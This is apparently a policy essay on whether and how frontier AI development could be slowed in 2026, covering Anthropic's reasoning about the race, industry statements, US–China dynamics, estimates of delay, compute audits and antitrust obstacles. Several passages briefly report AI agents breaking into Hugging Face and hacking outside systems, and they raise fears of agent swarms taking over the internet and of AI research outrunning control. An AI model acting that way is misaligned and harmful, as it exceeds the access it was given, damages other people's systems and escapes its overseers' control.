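Anthropic replied that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Amodei went further. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes him as telling CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary. Amodei wants to slow down, but he still thinks that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. Paddo therefore overstates the difference in saying that Amodei accepted the diagnosis but prescribed the opposite treatment. Still, Amodei's agreement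 about the danger does not address Coxon's claim that the race itself will gradually lower a careful company's standards.

Amodei could make a better reply by separating the decision to enter a race from the decision to leave it. In the original example, entering gained nothing because it raised the rivals' risk from 20% to 25%. If the careful company left and the rivals kept racing each other just as hard, their risk would stay at 25%. Leaving would then raise the total risk from 20% to 25%, so the company should stay even though it had no good reason to enter.

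This is a serious defence of Anthropic as it now exists, but an uncomfortable one, because the company is staying partly because of a danger that its own arrival made worse. The argument also leaves out a third possibility, that the company could stay but stop pushing the frontier. If that reduced its chance of winning to one in five and the rivals' risk to 22%, the total risk would be 19.6%, slightly better than if it continued to race. With less favourable numbers, the result would be slightly worse. So showing that the company should not quit does not show that it should go as fast as it does.

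Leaving can have effects beyond the loss of one person's work. Coxon urged researchers not to treat "it's happening anyway" as a reason to carry on without objecting, but to use the moment to demand different conditions. His posts drew well over 100 million views, and senior staff at both companies said publicly that they shared some of his fears. His departure mattered because of these responses, since the absence of one pretraining researcher would hardly have slowed Anthropic down.

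### Should the leading company set the pace?

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, objects to the power that the argument gives to whoever accepts it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he grants that Amodei is sincere and probably better than his rivals. But he notes that when Amodei called for a slower race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He thinks Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require competitors to do what it already does.

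That last fact is weaker evidence than Karpf suggests. A company that sincerely believed in its precautions would also want others to adopt them, so the proposals look much the same whether the motive is safety or advantage. A better test is whether the company supports rules that would hurt it more than its rivals. Amodei's list includes some sacrifices, but limits on the leading company's speed would be a harder test than most of them.

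Karpf's criticism of the outside evaluators is more convincing. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the law requires it. He argues that if Anthropic's evaluators earn far less than the employees they work beside, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, whose fraud the accounting firm failed to stop.

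Anthropic has since given six people from the evaluation group METR this kind of access. It can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. The lack of a veto reduces the risk of censorship, but not the risk that evaluators will go easy on a future employer. No law prevents Anthropic from ending the arrangement.

Karpf also accuses Amodei of wanting the industry to regulate itself. This was a little unfair even in September, when Amodei called on governments to require evaluators at every frontier developer, and it fits his November essay less well, since that essay is mostly about legislation. The race to the top and the law can work together, because a voluntary practice shows that a rule is workable, and the rule then binds the companies that would never have copied the practice.

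### Everyone can think they are the careful one

Google's rivals have used this argument repeatedly. OpenAI began as a responsible alternative to Google, as Anthropic later did to OpenAI. Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, started xAI in 2023 after warning about the direction other companies were taking. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, promising to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Each newcomer could be safer than the last, but if five developers each think they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, and all five have added to the competition.

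A modest error in the entrant's estimate of its own risk can reverse the calculation. Suppose entry raises the rivals' risk only to 22%, and the entrant still has a one-in-three chance of winning. If its own risk is 10%, as it believes, the total risk falls from 20% to 18% and the entrant should enter. If its own risk is really 18%, the total rises to 20.7%. The entrant would still be safer than every rival, but not by enough to offset the haste it caused.

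Companies have strong incentives to make this kind of error. Nolan reported that Anthropic's planned share sale might value it at close to $2 trillion. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, the AI-risk researcher Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) asks whether it changes the morality of building something that threatens everyone if "you get paid billions of dollars along the way". He doesn't claim to know the answer, but he argues that anyone who does build it has an even greater duty to do everything they can to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

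People can have this bias without being greedy. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic selects for altruistic people and that Amodei cares deeply about the world, but he thinks the bias starts with that altruism. If you think your company is more likely than others to do good, keeping it ahead looks altruistic, and compromises that keep it there become easier to justify. He was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that might make Anthropic fall behind.

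The same belief can distort a company's view of its rivals. According to the Chinese summary, when OpenAI published data about its training progress, people at Anthropic were more inclined to see this as a competitive tactic than as a sincere attempt to cooperate. If OpenAI were serious about safety, Anthropic would have had less reason to stay ahead of it. Zarkesh says he noticed only after leaving how much this reasoning had shaped his own judgement. In an assurance game, both sides do best when they cooperate, so a company that fails to recognise a willing partner can miss the best outcome for both.

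People who leave have biases too. Umoh observes in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the longer someone has taken part in work they later call dangerous, the harder it is to tell principled dissent from an attempt to clear their name. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they were due, which is some evidence of sincerity, but he still owns part of OpenAI.

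A developer can guard against its own bias by stating which results would make it stop, before it comes under pressure, and letting someone else judge whether they have occurred. It can also say what kind of rival it would be content to lose to, as OpenAI's charter did in general terms. Anthropic's earlier scaling policy partly adopted the first safeguard. Amodei now writes that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". He probably means it, but the promise applies only if the company changes its mind, and a company that has persuaded itself to race would be among the last to do that.

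## Could AI development be slowed?

By December 2026, leaders of the four top American AI companies had all said that AI should advance more slowly. They wanted pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable models improve while development continues. So far they have agreed on the idea much more than they have acted on it, and each company that held back did so alone.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

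In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,386 of them have signed, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. The statement warns that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control it. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It does not yet ask anyone to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to create common knowledge that the companies might need to coordinate. Such common knowledge could help if the race is an assurance game.

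*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the mood to a motor race under a yellow flag, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement. Altman then told his staff that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

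Amodei published his first essay on pacing that September. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because progress had sped up sharply since the summer. After the Hugging Face attack, he also feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

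He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to check compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI said within 24 hours that they agreed with Amodei, but they did not all mean the same thing. Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman supported independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing did not mean stopping.

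The Trump administration wanted AI companies to police themselves. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of control that the accord asks for: safeguards on each model, an internal team to check the safeguards, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all. These controls address safety without limiting the speed of development, and they create no new legal requirements.

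Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the problem as largely solved. The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before their models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If that report is right, a company's promise to police itself is worth little unless someone outside the company enforces it.

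The US and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a hotline for reporting incidents. Within days, however, Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). He then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Bessent among its members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). In November Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but neither leader promised to slow AI development. Trump gave no details of the guardrails, and China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

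On 30 November, Amodei said a law might include risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a power to block models whose abilities had outgrown their safeguards. The speed limit would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) says Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

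OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. It calls for shared safety standards and for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also says it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

### How much time have these steps bought?

Amodei considers six weeks a very substantial delay, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown. The two assessments are compatible because a company can lose much of its lead through a delay that hardly affects the technology. Anthropic's researchers are still working, and can use the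 six weeks to find better methods for the postponed training run.

The AI Futures Project has made similar estimates for stronger measures.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- |
| Six-week delay to one model's initial training | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
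| 60–90-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 months; 3.5–5 months |
| 15% cap on the computing power used to improve models | About a year until AI progress accelerates explosively |

These are median results from the group's own model, with wide uncertainty, and nobody has tested that model on a real slowdown. The ranking is more believable than the numbers, because a rule that affects all of a company's research should delay progress more than one that affects a single stage of training.

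Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models to illustrate why it matters which stage of training a rule limits. GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting unseen text after their initial training, but o3 scored 149 on a scale of general capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. A limit on initial training alone would encourage companies to put more effort into this later stage, which has its own safety problems.

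The starting speed matters too. The evaluation group METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company in that position could slow by a quarter and still improve its models one and a half times as fast as it did in 2025.

Investors do not seem to have reacted badly to Anthropic's delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. But share prices move for many reasons, and AI stocks had fallen in September when the whole industry was discussing a slowdown. Investors may worry less about a six-week delay at one company than about a rule that would reduce every company's growth.

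### Would China stop?

Many others share Bessent's view that China won't pause, and Chinese policy gives it some support. Since 2017 the government has aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and in 2025 it adopted a plan to put AI to use throughout the economy. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, has said that his goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has talked about building superintelligence.

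But wanting to develop AI is different from being determined to develop it at any speed and any risk. Since 2023, China has required companies to assess the security of chatbots and similar services before offering them to the public. The rules mostly address political content and social stability, so they are weak evidence of worry about superintelligence, but they show that the Chinese government is willing and able to make its companies wait.

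At least one Chinese company has also given up some capability for safety. In October 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one was still far better at hacking. Moonshot accepted a smaller improvement, which is roughly what Anthropic means by pacing.

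The United States has not offered to slow AI development, so China has never had to decide how to respond. Until it does, neither China's statements about human control nor American predictions that China would cheat are good evidence of what China would do. Similarly, nobody tested whether Stalin was willing to give up the hydrogen bomb.

China's capacity is easier to measure than its intentions. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), the research group Epoch AI compared Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. The Chinese site had about 7% of the American one's computing capacity. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

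Comparing two sites does not measure the total computing power of China and the United States, and Chinese companies can rent chips abroad. Still, the gap is large enough that China is unlikely to overtake the United States quickly by spending more on the same methods.

The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in chips. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and trail the leading American models by some months. If so, a very large advantage in chips has given the United States only a short lead. Chinese engineers have made good use of scarce hardware, but they have also learned from American work.

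### How long would an American lead last?

Suppose the United States is nine months ahead of China and stops completely while China continues at full speed. China will catch up in nine months. If the United States instead slows to half speed, China will take 18 months to catch up, but American models will still be only nine months behind where they would otherwise have been. Unless China slows down too, the United States can't delay its models by more than nine months without falling behind.

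| American speed | Chinese speed | Time until China catches up | American delay by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% | 9 months | 9 months |
| 50% | 100% | 18 months | 9 months |
| 50% | 75% | 3 years | 18 months |
| 50% | 60% | 7½ years | 3 years 9 months |
| 50% | 50% | Never | Keeps growing |

China's speed therefore matters a great deal, and it depends partly on what Americans do. Chinese companies can train their models on the output of American ones, a technique called distillation, and may also steal algorithms or the models themselves. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that if American companies slowed down, their rivals would have less to copy or steal. Nobody has measured this effect well, but if it reduced China's speed by a quarter, the United States could get twice as much delay from the same lead.

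Export controls could help too. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills to tighten American controls on chips, and thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. But US policy has been inconsistent. In December 2025, Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell its H200 chips, which are well ahead of Huawei's, to approved Chinese customers. The US government can't reasonably present China's progress as inevitable if it allows sales that help China catch up.

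Chip controls will probably become less effective over time. DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's newest chips were already handling substantial traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Answering users' questions is less demanding than training a frontier model, but using Huawei's chips for it frees other chips for training.

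The table assumes steady progress, which may not last. If AI takes over most AI research, the country with more chips could pull away from the other. Its leaders could then slow down with less risk of losing their lead, but they would also be more tempted to keep going because the lead would be more valuable.

Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. But an American lead of 6 to 12 months allows a delay of at most one year unless China also slows down. Lifland thinks that even a year or two would be far too little, and that making superintelligence safe would take many years. If he is right, a purely American slowdown can at best provide time to negotiate.

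### The case against racing

In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to develop AI would be a mistake for powerful countries even if they cared only about their own futures.

Critics of an AI race argue that it is more dangerous than its supporters admit. They say it makes catastrophes, including nuclear conflict, more likely and reduces the chance that safety research will work. A laboratory that finds a warning sign in a model needs time to understand it, and a race takes away that time just when models become strange enough to require careful study.

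Winning the race to AGI may also be worth less than it seems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to build AGI could completely dominate the rest. A six-month lead in software would not let the American navy find every Chinese missile submarine, and a country that keeps a few of its nuclear weapons can still deter an attack. Supporters of racing need the winner's advantage to be large enough to justify the danger but not so large that it provokes a war. Coming second is bad but survivable if the winner can't dominate the loser. If domination is possible, the loser has strong reason to sabotage or attack the project before it succeeds.

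Finally, they think cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, could provide most of the benefits of winning at much lower risk. The hotline and the dialogue are a very modest start on such cooperation.

This argument is persuasive against racing for total supremacy but less so against racing for a smaller advantage, because a country might gain a great deal from better cyberweapons or faster economic growth without dominating anyone. Supporters of racing can also reply that cooperation is an alternative only if the other side agrees to it.

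Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also wrote *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* with a third author. That paper is more pessimistic about governments, which might dismiss the danger or race in spite of it. The politics of 2026 partly supports this view. Trump took the idea of superintelligence seriously enough to rename AI after it, and then told the companies to press ahead. The paper also notes that superintelligence may eventually need less specialised hardware. This adds some urgency, because governments would then find an agreement much easier to enforce in the next few years than later.

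### The case for continuing

Amodei still believes a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", and he gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and people can build it safely. He adds that systems built by careful developers will be among the best defences against those built by careless or malicious ones. If a less scrupulous company or country is going to release a model that can break into hospitals and power stations, the people defending those facilities will want a better model.

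His first reason is a strong argument against a unilateral pause that outlasts the American lead, but it doesn't apply to a pause that China also joins, if each side can verify the other's compliance. Any pause, even a joint one, would delay AI's benefits, which is a reason to avoid it. People who fear AI sometimes give this delay too little weight. Amodei's father, for example, died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later.

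As a rough calculation, suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of the 60 million or so deaths that occur each year. Delaying it by a year would then lead to 6 million more deaths. But about 8 billion people are alive, so the delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.075 percentage points. A fall from 10% to 9.9% would be enough. Someone who puts the whole risk below 0.075% should oppose the delay, as should someone who thinks the extra year would not make AI any safer.

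The disagreement is therefore mostly about how dangerous AI is and how much researchers could do with more time. Amodei's third reason, that people can build AI safely, supports pacing development as much as continuing it, since he thinks they need more time to build it safely.

Amodei's claim that a pause is infeasible is weaker. Anthropic could pause alone, but its rivals would carry on without it. A pause by everyone is infeasible only if the leading companies and governments won't agree to it, and Amodei leads one of those companies. When he says publicly that a pause can't happen, he makes one slightly less likely, for the same reason that the employees' statement made coordination slightly more likely.

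Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume only if China were determined to race regardless, and would then go as slowly as possible without losing. If the talks failed after three months, the United States would have used up a quarter to a half of its lead. That loss would be real but limited, and the United States would have some evidence of China's intentions instead of a guess.

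### What a slowdown would need

A slowdown is easier to arrange if few companies can build the technology, outsiders can see what those companies use to build it, inspectors can check the companies' claims, somebody can enforce the rules, and the companies can legally cooperate.

An agreement to slow AI development would involve few companies, since only four American developers and a handful of Chinese ones are at or near the frontier. However, nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so each more capable release permanently raises the level of AI capability that no agreement can control.

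Chips and data centres are also fairly visible. A handful of suppliers make the most advanced chips, and a large data centre needs as much electricity as a city. But satellite pictures can't show whether the chips inside are running an existing model for customers or training a new one. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and let independent auditors check the figures. In one example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to make its models more capable, 19% to serve customers, and only 4% for other research, such as safety. A cap on the first figure would shift chips to the other uses, so the company could keep earning money from its existing models.

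Such audits would require inspectors to work inside the companies. METR's staff have begun to do so at Anthropic, as have four outside groups at OpenAI. METR estimated Anthropic's progress from internal data and interviews with staff, which shows that outsiders can learn something useful about speed. But Anthropic had invited METR, and no comparable group is known to work inside a Chinese company. The hotline lets one government tell the other about an accident, but it does not let either check whether the other is training a forbidden model.

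Enforcement is the weakest part of efforts to slow AI development. No American law limits how fast companies may improve their models. California requires frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies worth more than $1 trillion. In August the White House was planning to vet frontier models before release, but the accord it signed in September relies on the companies' own controls.

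Amodei wants the government to be able to block a model's release, as well as its training or use inside a company. Lifland agrees but warns that officials would have to make contested judgements because the science of measuring AI risk is still poor. Amodei also wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, while some in Washington want it to override state laws. Congress may become more willing to act. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and reports growing calls for restrictions.

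Until Congress acts, competing AI companies that agree to limit what they produce may be breaking antitrust law, even if they do it for safety. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (as xAI's parent now calls its AI business), claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

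Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for companies to share safety methods or agree on tests, but relying on it to agree to train smaller models would be much riskier. A law limiting every company's speed would avoid this problem, because companies obeying the same law have not made an agreement with each other.

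None of the obstacles to slowing AI development is physical. Chips are scarce, there are few developers, and evaluators already work at two of them. Congress could remove most of the obstacles within the United States. An agreement between the United States and China would be much harder to reach, because both governments would have to accept inspections that neither has so far offered.

### Could a delay backfire?

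Some critics argue that a slowdown would lead to a more dangerous jump in AI development later. Chip makers would keep producing and researchers would keep having ideas, so when the limit ended, companies could use the accumulated chips and ideas at once, a problem known as an overhang. For example, if a company had cut its research from 64% of its computing power to 15% under Larsen and Dean's proposal and the cap then disappeared overnight, it could immediately more than quadruple the computing power it uses for research.

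The objection is a good reason to lift a limit gradually, which a regulator could do by raising the cap a few points every month. Companies would also buy fewer chips if they expected the limit to last, since they buy many of them to train larger models. They would still need chips to serve customers, so some overhang would remain. Ideas are harder to control than chips, because a researcher can improve an algorithm without a large data centre. A rule that restricts only the largest training runs would barely affect this work, while a cap on all research computing would slow at least the part that needs experiments.

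An overhang also has to be weighed against what people learn during the delay. A jump after a year's delay may be less dangerous than steady progress without the delay if companies spend the year on alignment, but more dangerous if they spend it preparing for the jump. Evaluators who can see how companies use their chips could tell which they are doing.

Others fear that careful companies would slow down and reckless ones would overtake them. This is a serious objection to voluntary pacing. If Anthropic waits 60 days before using each new model for research and xAI does not wait, xAI gains ground with each model. The objection is much weaker against a law that applies to both companies, unless the law drives development to another country. A company that wanted to leave would need a country with enough electricity and a government willing to ignore American pressure, as well as chips that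 the United States and its allies largely control.

China remains the exception, because it has its own electricity, engineers and chip industry. An American law could not bind Moonshot or DeepSeek, though it could leave them with less American work to copy. When Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, signed the July statement, he warned that pacing would work only if countries did it together, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".
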